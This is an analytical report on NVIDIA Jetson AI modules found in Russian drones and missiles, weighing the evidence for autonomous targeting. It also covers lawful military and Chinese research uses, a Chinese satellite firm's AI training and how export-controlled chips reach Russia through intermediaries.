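Nearly all the finds come from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and wants tighter sanctions on it. Nobody else is likely to have much wreckage, because the weapons land in Ukraine. Ukraine's interest in sanctions gives more reason to doubt its claims about what a module did than its claims that the module was there, because investigators can fairly easily check a photograph of a marked circuit board with the manufacturer, while claims about autonomy are harder to verify.

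Many of the reports originate with one man, Beskrestnov, who is widely known as "Flash". He published the photographs of the Shahed with a Jetson, reported both the missing and the newly added radio equipment on the V2U, and warned about the Molniya. News reports in early July 2026 call him an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, while the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026) calls him a former one. He often publishes photographs that support his claims, but several articles quoting him still count as only one source.

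The main cases look like this:

| Weapon | Jetson first reported | Part | Best evidence for the part | Best evidence that it selects targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 | March 2023 | Jetson TX2 | Photographs of a dismantled drone | Weak: other accounts have a person choosing |
| V2U | June 2025 | Jetson Orin in a Leetop minicomputer | Official identification with photographs | Official statement, missing radio parts and behaviour |
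| Shahed MS001 | June 2025 | Jetson Orin Nano kit | Photographs and a database entry | One official's claim |
| Molniya | July to August 2026 | Jetson Orin | Seen by reporters and identified by NVIDIA | Recovered software, as Ukrainian experts describe it |
| S-71M missile | August 2026 | Jetson Orin | Photographed part with markings | None published |

### The Lancet-3 and reconnaissance drones

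The Lancet-3 is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can search or wait over an area before it strikes. ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov, produces it. In March 2023 the Ukrainian military showed the inside of a captured Lancet, which contained a TX2, one of the older Jetson modules.

The fullest inventory is in Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. It relies on photographs and other material from the internet, not on an examination of the drone. That is enough to identify a module but not to determine what it was doing, and the report is inconsistent about the module's role. According to its key findings, the Jetson lets the Lancet seek and track objects autonomously, alone or in groups. The more detailed discussion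 calls the AI capabilities "purported" and describes a more modest role, in which the module helps to spot possible targets and passes the information to an operator on the ground.

The modest version fits the other evidence better. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, which has also kept a database of foreign parts, describes a drone that follows a target and attacks on the operator's command. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, says that drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing contact with the operator but still relied on people to tell targets apart.

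The same analysis dates Russia's first use of machine vision in drones to the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023, at least a few months after the TX2 was photographed. That date may be slightly late, or ZALA may have installed the computer before the software was ready. If the software wasn't ready, the AI module that investigators looked at in March 2023 did not yet guide the weapon.

Autonomy in the Lancet still seems to have been experimental three years later. Kyiv Post reports that in 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence described the Lancet and a similar drone, the Scalpel, as guided by operators in real time, and said Russia was trying to add autonomy to the Lancet. Euromaidan Press' *GUR* reports from the same release that the AI modules being tested are "based on" the Jetson, which is less specific than identifying a part. Weapons developers told Euromaidan Press that NVIDIA boards are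 useful for this but expensive.

Reports of Jetson modules in ZALA's reconnaissance drones should count as unconfirmed. They are easy to confuse with the Lancet finds because, according to Euromaidan Press, the Lancet can be set up for either reconnaissance or attack. The only reconnaissance drone that Faragasso connects with NVIDIA is the M5, which a different company, Albatross, makes in the Alabuga industrial zone. Citing the company's online catalogue, Faragasso's report says in one place that Albatross sought NVIDIA modules for the M5 and in another that it uses them. The catalogue is rare evidence from the Russian side, but it shows only what the company offers, and the report cites no recovered M5 with a Jetson inside.

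### The V2U

On 9 June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published photographs of parts from the V2U, a drone that Russian forces were using near Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine. The drone used a minicomputer from the Chinese company Leetop that contained a Jetson Orin module. The agency said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

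Reports differ on the Leetop model. The official statement and Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* call it the A203. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) calls it the A603 and describes it as a carrier board, and Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* gives the same number. Different samples may have had different boards, or somebody may have corrected or miscopied the number. The disagreement doesn't affect the identification of the NVIDIA module, but anyone trying to trace the sale would need to know which product to ask Leetop about.

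The claim about selecting targets is harder to assess. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that, according to the technical summary military intelligence published with the parts, the AI system recognises objects and can automatically guide the drone to the target. That description would fit a drone whose operator chooses the target. These early samples also connected to the mobile phone network with a Ukrainian SIM card, and Defence Blog reports that an operator could use this link to fly the drone by video. The V2U carried only one satellite-navigation unit and would have been easy to jam without some alternative, which gave the investigators a separate reason to think it navigated by camera. But that is not evidence that it could choose a target.

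A later V2U provided stronger evidence of autonomy. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reported in 2025 that its mobile modem was missing, which Beskrestnov took to mean that the drone could search for targets on its own. He also said that a drone had attacked a crowd in a market. The attack could have been a software error, but it is weak evidence of autonomy because an operator could have done it deliberately.

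*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. It gives three reasons: Ukrainian analysts found no parts through which an operator could control the V2U drone, its Orin computer was powerful enough to run the necessary software, and its behaviour in battle was consistent with autonomy. "Likely" seems about right. The first reason is the strongest, but it rules out only live control by an operator, and the computer's power shows only that autonomy was possible.

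Analysts' findings about one V2U may not apply to another, because Russia evidently flies the drone both with and without a link to an operator. In February 2026, Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reported one with a mesh modem, a radio that passes signals from drone to drone and allows real-time control. The model name alone therefore doesn't establish that a V2U attack was autonomous. This applies, for example, to the attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv that Gwara Media dates to May 2026.

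### The Shahed with a camera

On 19 June 2025, ten days after the V2U announcement, Beskrestnov published photographs of a Shahed-136 with a camera, a radio link and a Jetson Orin. The Shahed-136 is an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia also builds as the Geran-2. Most Shaheds fly to coordinates set before launch. UAS Vision's *Russia's New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* says that operators could steer this one by radio from up to 150 kilometres away, and that this was the first confirmed combat use of such a version.

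War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), a database entry from 27 June, identifies a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit in what appears to be the same type of drone. Tom's Hardware later described the MS001's computer as the faster Orin NX. The database entry deserves more weight because the people who had the part published it within days of the find.

Who built the drone is also in dispute. Polkovnyk HSH, a Telegram channel with links to the Ukrainian military, examined the photographs and concluded that the drone was built in Iran, citing a new Iranian-made antenna among other things. If the channel was right, Iran may have resumed deliveries of complete Shaheds to Russia for the first time since 2023. The title of the database entry uses both names, Shahed-136 and Geran-2, which leaves the question open. In 2026, according to Kyiv Post, Ukrainian military intelligence cited similar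 modules in "Iranian-made" Shaheds as a sign of cooperation between Russia and Iran.

Which export controls failed depends on who installed the Jetson. If an Iranian factory did, somebody got the module past the embargo on Iran, and the rules for Russia may not have applied until the finished drone went to Russia. If a Russian workshop added it to an imported airframe, the module had to reach Russia separately.

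Polkovnyk HSH thought that the module steered the drone in the last part of its flight, like the seeker in the nose of a missile. A Ukrainian military official called the MS001 a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own, Tom's Hardware reported, but this is doubtful. A year later Beskrestnov, who had published the original photographs and does not tend to play down Russian technology, said in an interview quoted by Gwara Media that it was only "a question of time" before Shaheds started using neural networks to identify targets. This suggests that the MS001 was not already doing so routinely. The radio link also suggests that a person could choose the target, with the Jetson helping the drone to hit it.

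### The Molniya and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia makes in large numbers. Beskrestnov says in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 a month, although only some of them have AI. In the earlier machine-vision version, an operator seems to have confirmed the target. According to Kohanets in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*, Beskrestnov reported in October 2025 that intercepted video showed Molniyas locking on to targets automatically. If Ukraine could intercept the video, the drones were still transmitting it, presumably to an operator.

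The version that appeared in 2026 had a camera and a computer but no antenna for an operator's signals. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing it since May over Zaporizhzhia, a large city close to the front. On 3 July, Beskrestnov said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) that the Russians were now using it there "en masse", and warned that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, would no longer protect people. The later press accounts call the same system experimental, which could also be true if Russia was testing it by firing large numbers at the city.

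Three days after that warning, on 6 July, a Molniya killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48 near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack in late August. Tom's Hardware's summary, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, says that people sent the drone to the petrol station and onboard software then chose the exact point to hit, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It had been flying in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air defence officials said that none of them was sending radio signals.

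#### Whether the chip was a Jetson

In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was in a recovered Molniya. The link to NVIDIA was then largely speculation, based on the drone's resemblance to the V2U.

Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the module inside each. NVIDIA confirmed from photographs that the hardware was a Jetson Orin, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). A manufacturer's identification of its own product is about as reliable as a laboratory test, which the Times account doesn't include, particularly when the company would presumably have preferred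 a different answer. But the photographs can't prove that the modules were in the drones when they landed, so readers still have to rely on the Ukrainian officials for that.

The evidence is weaker for the drone that killed the three people. Meduza notes that its wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article. Tom's Hardware says that investigators recovered modules from this attack as well as from intact test drones, while The Insider mentions Jetson modules only in the wreckage of other Russian drones. The fatal drone very likely had the same computer as others of its type, but the public evidence for its own module is an official statement.

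#### What the investigators read from the modules

The recovered modules were not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read their contents. They reported finding images of the local terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course without satellite navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack.

The code matters more than the missing antenna. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna might be following a pre-programmed route, like a basic cruise missile. A list of objects the software can recognise would not be enough either, because a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack might use one to highlight possible targets on a screen. Together they are much stronger evidence that the drone attacks without an operator's approval, because a drone that can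 recognise propane tanks but cannot contact an operator has little use for that ability except to attack them.

The evidence about the code is weaker because the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. Reporters saw the hardware and NVIDIA identified it, but these accounts contain no report of anyone outside Ukraine testing the software. An independent programmer with a copy could check whether recognising an object was enough to trigger an attack, or whether the drone also needed an instruction received before take-off.

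The investigators' conclusion is also narrower than some of the headlines. People chose the city, the petrol station and the category of object, and the software chose among the matching objects it saw on arrival. That still counts as selecting a target, and it removes the person who might have called off the attack on seeing civilians. But the three people died because the drone hit a building it should have flown around, not because the software mistook them for a propane tank. Better target recognition would not have saved them, though a human pilot watching the video might have avoided the building.

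#### Whether these were the first such deaths

Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports that her judgement holds if the findings about the attack are confirmed.

The word "documented" matters here too, because earlier deaths are possible, though nobody seems to have matched a particular death to a drone without an operator before July 2026. CSIS's April report had already said that Russia continued to use its probably autonomous system despite civilian casualties, and Beskrestnov had described the attack on the market in 2025. Casualties include the injured, so the statements don't necessarily conflict.

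More cases may take time to confirm. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, but Beskrestnov said that an intercepted Molniya had a mechanism meant to destroy it if anyone opened it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026).

### The S-71M cruise missile

On 12 August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new Russian cruise missile launched from aircraft. The missile is much larger than the drones. Tom's Hardware, citing the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, gives it a range of up to 300 kilometres and a 250-kilogram warhead.

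The official announcement, in Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026), says the module "may indicate" that the missile uses artificial intelligence. It does not mention any recovered software or say that the missile chooses its own targets. Militarnyi went further than the announcement supports by crediting the missile with autonomous targeting, and other outlets repeated the claim.

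The published parts from the missile don't include a camera. Tom's Hardware made the case for AI guidance look stronger than it is by suggesting that the Jetson worked with a Chinese Honpho camera to recognise images and steer the missile at the end of its flight. The announcement covered 35 components from several weapons, and Defence Intelligence of Ukraine lists that camera as a part from the Geran-4, a jet-powered drone. The missile may well have a camera, since a Jetson would be an odd choice without one. Even then, the module could be matching terrain for navigation, recognising a building that planners had chosen before launch, or searching for targets by itself.

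The module is better documented, because the published photograph shows markings on the chip. They point to an Orin NX, either the 8- or 16-gigabyte version. Reports give different packaging dates for the chip. Tom's Hardware reads the markings as March 2025, and The Insider gives the same month for the module's manufacture. *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) gives October 2025.

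The chip had up to 17 months to get from the packaging factory to a missile that Ukraine could take apart if the March date is right, but ten months at most if the October date is right. The shorter period would leave much less time for second-hand sales and a long chain of resellers. NVIDIA could probably determine which date is right by comparing the module's serial number with its production records.

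## Use by other armed forces, lawful and unlawful

The US Army also flies drones that contain a Jetson Orin, so finding one in a military drone doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. That depends on who bought the module and whether the seller was allowed to supply them.

News reports often fail to distinguish between lawful military sales, military research and diversion. In a lawful military sale, an army or its supplier buys the module and no rule forbids it. In military research, a laboratory tests whether a module that anyone can order online could do a military job, and it rarely discloses in its published results how it got the module. Modules reach Russian weapons through diversion, which is illegal and usually involves intermediaries. Research and diversion can overlap, since a laboratory may get its module from someone who had no right to supply it.

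### An American drone with a Jetson inside

Skydio, a Californian drone maker, publishes the full specifications of its military reconnaissance drone, the X10D, which has two processors, a Jetson Orin and a Qualcomm QRB5165. The drone weighs just over two kilograms and flies for up to 40 minutes. Six navigation cameras detect obstacles in every direction. When hovering, the drone can hold its position to within 10 centimetres using cameras and motion sensors, or to within about a metre using satellite navigation. The Qualcomm chip's graphics processor processes the thermal camera's images, so the Jetson presumably handles much of the navigation and object recognition.

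The Pentagon added the X10D to its Blue UAS list in 2024, according to the US Air Force. The list names drones that meet the Pentagon's security requirements, and military units can buy them more easily. In March 2026 the US Army ordered more than 2,500 X10Ds for over $52 million, or about $21,000 each. Skydio calls this the Army's largest order of small drones from a single maker. Army Technology reports that Skydio has supplied every branch of the US military and 29 allied nations.

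After the find in the S-71M missile, NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that its Jetson Orin modules "are not designed for military purposes". That may well be true, but Skydio's X10D, a military drone approved by the Pentagon, uses the same civilian hardware. The military end-use rule doesn't affect NVIDIA's sales to Skydio, because it covers only certain foreign countries and their military users.

### Cheaper computers in Ukraine

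Many Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Most fly only once. An expert interviewed by GZERO Media said there is no point in putting an expensive computer on such a drone, and that Ukraine buys whatever Chinese and American components are cost-efficient. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, describes small AI models that run on cheap onboard chips and can lock on to targets up to two kilometres away.

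The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance computer called TFL-1. The pilot chooses a target, and the computer flies the last 500 metres, where jamming or the horizon often cuts the radio link. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reports that the armed forces have officially approved the company's products and use them, and that the products add only 10 to 20 per cent to a drone's cost. For a basic FPV drone, which costs roughly $500, that would be $50 to $100. This is too little to cover an Orin NX at €685 or the Orin Nano kit at $249.

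NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, discloses the hardware it uses. Its guidance software runs on the Raspberry Pi Zero 2, a hobbyist computer that costs about $15 and has no AI accelerator, according to *Ukraine’s Pursuit of Drone Autonomy* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

These systems mostly do the easier job of following a target that a pilot has already picked. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), summarising an investigation by the Kyiv Independent, says that Ukraine had deployed thousands of AI-enabled systems but that fully autonomous drones were still "well out of reach" because a small drone can't carry enough computing power. This seems to be a limit on small, cheap drones, since Russia's V2U already carried a Jetson Orin by then, and CSIS later judged that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous system in combat.

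Skynode S, a guidance computer from the drone-software company Auterion, is an example of lawful European supply to an army at war. Janes reports that workers in Germany fit it to Shrike, a Ukrainian FPV drone. An operator marks a target on the video, and the drone then follows and hits it without further piloting, even if the target moves. Auterion sells the hardware and its own operating system as one package, so Skynode S isn't evidence that European weapon makers use Jetsons.

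### The Chinese scramjet study

The best-documented Chinese military research on a Jetson concerns engine simulation, not target recognition. In *One-dimensional modeling of scramjet based on GPU parallel acceleration* (2024), Wen, Su and colleagues used a Jetson TX2i, a rugged version of the TX2, to simulate a scramjet. A scramjet is an engine for hypersonic vehicles that burns fuel in air still moving faster than sound. The researchers came from Dalian University of Technology and the Beijing Power Machinery Institute, which belongs to the state missile maker CASIC.

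A flight controller that calculated the pressure and temperature along the engine in real time could adjust the fuel and detect faults. Detailed airflow simulations are far too slow for this, so the team used a simpler model. It divides the engine's isolator and combustor into as many as 500 slices from front to back and applies the conservation of mass, momentum and energy to each one. The model repeats this calculation many times in each control cycle, and the number of repetitions rises in proportion to the number of slices. The work therefore grows with the square of the number of slices, so 500 slices take about 51 times as much computing as 70. The team aimed to complete each cycle in 25 milliseconds.

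A GPU is fast only when it can do many calculations at once. In the original model, each slice depended on the result from the slice in front of it, so the processor had to calculate them in order. The researchers changed the model so that each slice uses its neighbour's result from the previous repetition, which lets the GPU calculate all 500 slices in parallel. This makes the answer slightly out of date, but the largest error they measured in pressure was 6.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than the noise in the sensors.

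They also moved the most frequently used numbers into the GPU's fastest memory, which turned out to be essential. The table gives the time per control cycle with 500 slices.

| Version | Mach 4 | Mach 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, original code | 631 ms | 1,414 ms |
| Ordinary processor, tuned code | 91 ms | 162 ms |
| One GPU core, tuned code | 2,435 ms | 4,493 ms |
| Whole GPU, before memory changes | 40 ms | 74 ms |
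| Whole GPU, final version | 13 ms | 24 ms |

The final version met the target at every speed tested, but this was a bench test in which Mach 7 was a simulation input. The controller didn't fly, and Wen and colleagues don't claim that it has been fielded in a weapon. They say that using it in a hypersonic vehicle would still require a model of the air inlet, corrections for shock waves and further work on the data.

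In *how Chinese scientists rigged a low-cost AI computer chip*, a South China Morning Post article, Chen wrote that the researchers had installed the module in a hypersonic aircraft capable of more than Mach 7 and that it had increased the aircraft's range. The study reports neither. Chen also wrote that calculations which used to take seconds now take 25 milliseconds. The longest times in the study come from running everything on a single GPU core, a deliberately slow baseline. The speedup over tuned code on the same module's ordinary processor was just under sevenfold.

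The study didn't use a neural network either. It used the TX2i as a small, light parallel computer, with a total processing performance of only about 20.

It is unclear whether the institute got its module lawfully. An American company that knowingly supplied a missile-engine institute today would need a licence under the military end-use rule, assuming the TX2i has the same classification as other Jetsons. But BIS added that class of product to the rule only in 2020, and NVIDIA had been selling the TX2i since about 2018. The rule wouldn't have covered a purchase before that change, although an Entity List entry could have.

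### Chinese patents and procurement

Broader evidence on the Chinese armed forces mostly concerns data-centre chips. In October 2025 Reuters published a review of military procurement records and patents. The review found 35 patents that mentioned NVIDIA's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *China's autonomous military combat drone powered by DeepSeek highlights Nvidia reliance* (Tom's Hardware). Most of the A100 patents came from the National University of Defense Technology and other institutions that do research for the military. One dated from June 2025, but it is not publicly known whether its inventors got their chips before or after the export controls.

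Reuters also reported that the P60, an autonomous military vehicle made by the state arms company Norinco, uses AI from DeepSeek. The details are secret, so the report doesn't establish whether the vehicle carries an NVIDIA module, carries a Chinese one, or connects to a remote computer.

The Wire China found that around a fifth of NVIDIA's partners in China had sought to supply organisations on the Entity List or affiliated with the Chinese military. This is a reason to worry about the partners, but it doesn't show that they delivered any chips. NVIDIA replied that companies can join its partner network without receiving any products from it. Neither this figure nor the patent count separates out embedded modules, so the scramjet study is much better evidence of Chinese military interest in Jetsons.

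NVIDIA's other defence is that China has plenty of domestic chips, and that small quantities of old, second-hand products don't "enable anything new". This argument is fairly strong for training large models, which takes thousands of chips, but weaker for embedded modules, because a drone needs only one.

### Iran and the groups it backs

There is little public evidence that Iran uses embedded AI modules. The strongest evidence is the MS001, the Shahed drone with a Jetson Orin Nano kit, but it is unclear whether Iran or Russia fitted the module.

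In October 2025 BIS added Chinese electronics distributors to the Entity List, alleging that they had helped to obtain American components found in drones used by Iran-backed groups. The allegation supports a case of diversion, but the components may not have included AI modules, since drones also contain many ordinary American chips, such as those that regulate power or store data.

In April 2025, the United States accused Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company, of supplying satellite images to the Houthis in Yemen. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, groups this with Chinese satellite companies' support for the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Satellite images could help the Houthis aim even a drone that has no AI on board.

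### The satellite company and its 16 A800s

In December 2026, CNBC reported that Chang Guang had used NVIDIA chips to train an AI model for finding military targets, and had built a satellite that Iran used to watch American bases. CNBC relied on documents from Tesari, a private intelligence firm. The chips were A800s, the data-centre chip that NVIDIA made to comply with the American export limits of 2022.

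In *CGEarthEye*, the company's own researchers confirm the training (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They say they used 16 A800s for 150 days to train a family of five models on 15 million unlabelled images, so that the models would learn general features of the ground from above. Engineers can then adapt a model to a particular job with a much smaller set of labelled images. In a test on a district of Shenzhen, one adapted model found 83 per cent of the construction cranes, compared with 75 per cent for a version of YOLO.

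Cranes are a civilian example, but the same method would work for aircraft on a runway. In a stock exchange filing, Chang Guang called its technology a critical component of "a global database of key military targets", according to Mint's account of the CNBC report.

The connection to Iran is a satellite called TEE-01B. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, says that a Beijing company called The Earth Eye commissioned it and Chang Guang built it. Clubic's *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran* notes that the Financial Times named The Earth Eye as the builder, while CNBC named Chang Guang. Kharon's account probably explains the discrepancy. Leaked Iranian documents obtained by the Financial Times show that Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought the satellite in September 2024. In March 2026 the satellite photographed American bases in Saudi Arabia and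 Jordan before and after Iranian strikes. China's foreign ministry denies the story, but in May the US State Department sanctioned both companies over satellite imagery supplied to Iran.

CNBC did not establish that the AI model had any part in the strikes. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* says it is unclear whether CGEarthEye processed the images. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* adds that the report doesn't show that the satellite used any AI, or that buying the satellite included access to the model. Chang Guang's researchers published their paper in July 2025, about ten months after the sale. It is not known whether the model existed when Iran bought the satellite. Mint's opening sentence therefore goes beyond the evidence when it says the chips trained an AI system "for" the Iranian satellite.

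It is also unclear whether anyone broke export law. NVIDIA could sell A800s to civilian customers in China for part of 2022 and 2023, but not to military users, and nobody has established when Chang Guang bought its chips. A sale in that period was probably lawful if the seller had no reason to suspect military work, but a seller who knew about the target database probably broke the law. NVIDIA says that its deliveries in China complied with the rules and that it stopped selling the A800 in 2023. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he didn't know how it had happened and would look into it.

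This case differs from the Jetson finds because the chips were used for training, before any weapon was involved. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, 16 A800s are about 260 times as fast as the GPU in one Orin NX, so the same training on that module would take roughly a century, even if it had enough memory. All five finished models, however, would fit in the memory of an Orin Nano. They have between 22 million and 1.1 billion parameters, which take up 44 megabytes to 2.2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. There is no evidence that Chang Guang or Iran has put any of the models on an Orin Nano.

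## How modules reach weapon makers, and who is responsible

According to Mint, the Jetson circuit boards in Russia's AI-equipped Molniya drones were stamped "Made in China", but it is still unclear how the Russian military got them. Customs records show that Russian companies have kept buying NVIDIA products through intermediaries since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although the published totals don't list Jetson modules separately.

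### Where knowledge of the buyer is lost

NVIDIA sells Jetsons largely through distributors, which supply robot makers, online shops and the companies that build carrier boards. Each seller normally knows who the buyer is and the buyer's stated use, but often knows nothing about the next sale.

| Company | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | The serial number and the distributor that bought the module | Which machine the module will go into |
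| Distributor | The customer, the size of the order and the declared use | Whether the customer will resell |
| Board maker | Who ordered the finished computer | Who will use it, if the customer is a trader |
| Reseller | Who paid and where to send the parcel | The buyer's real purpose |
| Freight agent | The sender, the recipient and the declared contents | Whether the declaration is true |

Modules are especially hard to trace once they reach a board maker. A company such as Leetop fits a Jetson to its own carrier board and sells the computer under its own name. The buyer may never appear in the records of NVIDIA or its distributors, and the customs papers may not mention NVIDIA. Investigators found a Leetop minicomputer in the V2U drone.

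Resale causes a similar problem. A robotics company that closes down can sell its modules to a dealer, who may not know where they came from and may have no contract with anyone higher up the supply chain. Even an honest dealer would have trouble telling NVIDIA who has them now.

The orders may look ordinary. Fifty modules is a normal purchase for a robotics start-up, but it is also enough for fifty attack drones. A distributor cannot treat every drone company as a suspect either, because the modules are also sold for civilian drones. When NVIDIA (2026) announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2 on 25 August, 13 days after Ukraine reported the find in the S-71M missile, it listed delivery and inspection drones among the intended uses. The new module runs trained models twice as fast as its predecessor, or uses 40 per cent less power at the same speed. Both improvements would be equally useful in a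 weapon.

### What Yle found in the customs records

In early December 2026 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published an investigation, based on customs data, which found that Russian companies had bought at least €100 million of NVIDIA products from more than 300 suppliers since February 2022, according to Minfin's *Чипы Nvidia оказались в российских ракетах и дронах* (2026). More of the suppliers had links to China than to any other country, and others were in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia. Most of the suppliers shipped NVIDIA products to Russia only once. Yle found no direct sales by NVIDIA. The company did not answer Yle's questions about how it checks the final recipients of its products.

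The US or the EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of the suppliers, about a quarter of the total. Some of the Russian buyers were on sanctions lists too, and some work directly for the arms industry.

The €100 million covers NVIDIA products in general, which also include gaming cards, data-centre accelerators and networking equipment, so Jetsons may account for only a small part of it. At the German shop price of €685, the whole sum would buy about 146,000 Orin NX modules, but it could instead have been spent on a few thousand H100s and no Jetsons. If Jetsons made up just 1 per cent of the value, that would still be roughly 1,500 modules at the same price, enough for as many drones. The number would be lower if Russian buyers paid a premium.

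Tom's Hardware's *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* says it is unclear which NVIDIA chips reached Russia, though its headline calls them GPUs and says investigators later found them in drones and cruise missiles. Investigators have found Jetsons in Russian weapons, but none of the reports on Yle's work matches a shipment in the customs data to a recovered part.

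The figure could also be too low. A search of customs records for NVIDIA products may miss a Jetson inside a computer declared under another company's brand, or inside a finished camera or robot. It would also miss anything that crossed the border without a proper declaration.

Some of the €100 million in trade may have been legal. Most of the goods were on an EU or US sanctions list when they left for Russia, which implies that some were not. A sale can also break American law without breaking the law of the country where the seller is based.

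Tom's Hardware takes the large number of one-time suppliers as a sign of how sophisticated Russia's smuggling is. Some may be companies set up for one deal and then abandoned. But others may be small traders that happened to fill a single order, or companies that sent Russia plenty of goods besides their one NVIDIA shipment. The sanctions on the 80 companies may also have been unrelated to NVIDIA products.

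### The two Finnish companies

Yle names two Finnish companies that had the same sanctioned Russian customer, Mayak of St Petersburg. Luminor, from Vantaa, sent Mayak NVIDIA microchips from Finland at least once, according to LB.ua's *Росія закупила продукції Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро в обхід санкцій* (2026). Prosecutors have charged the head of Luminor with violating sanctions, which he denies.

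The other company, Finnlife, acted as agent for a shipment of NVIDIA computer equipment from Turkey to Mayak. An agent usually handles customs documents and arranges transport, so Finnlife may never have owned or seen the goods. Finnlife had worked closely with Luminor on trade with Russia, and Mayak was already a customer.

Finnlife's owner had previously told Yle's journalists that the company did not violate sanctions, that EU customs authorities had cleared all its cargo, and that the goods were not on the sanctions lists. Clearance is fairly weak evidence, because customs officers work mainly from what the sender declares. EU customs also wouldn't normally clear goods that travel from Turkey to Russia without entering the EU. The description "computer equipment" is too vague to show whether the goods were on a list or whether the shipment contained any Jetsons.

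### Earlier studies of the trade

NVIDIA is a small part of Russia's chip imports. If Yle's data runs to late 2026, Russia's NVIDIA imports average a little over €20 million a year. ETN's *Pakotteet eivät auta* reports that Bloomberg obtained classified Russian trade statistics showing that more than $1 billion of advanced chips entered Russia in a single year, including chips from Intel, AMD, Analog Devices and STMicroelectronics. On those figures, NVIDIA's share would be around 2 per cent.

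Bloomberg's data didn't show who exported the chips or where the buyers got them. Yle's data identifies the suppliers, so it is far more useful for tracing a sale, but it covers only one manufacturer.

Tom's Hardware cites two larger totals from earlier reporting: $1.7 billion of Intel and AMD chips in 2023, and $4 billion of American chips that investigators traced to an address in Hong Kong. It calls the $4 billion "additional", but the two totals may well overlap. In a passage on NVIDIA technology reaching Russia, TechSpot's 2025 article *Russia field-testing new AI drone powered by Nvidia's Jetson Orin supercomputer* gives a US estimate of about $17 million. That is far below Yle's total, but the two figures may cover different periods.

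Postimees' *Более 20 финских компаний экспортируют в Россию товары военного назначения* describes an earlier Yle investigation that also used customs data. It covered more than 20 Finnish exporters, mostly small freight and logistics companies. At least nine of their Russian customers had direct links to the arms industry or the intelligence services, and one customer had published letters from the FSB, Russia's security service, thanking it for its cooperation.

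That investigation shows two limits of customs data. Finland might not appear in the records if goods reached Russia through another country. The records could also connect a Finnish company to a military supplier, but nobody knew whether the Russian military had used the particular goods that came from Finland. Yle therefore also used company registers and police and court documents.

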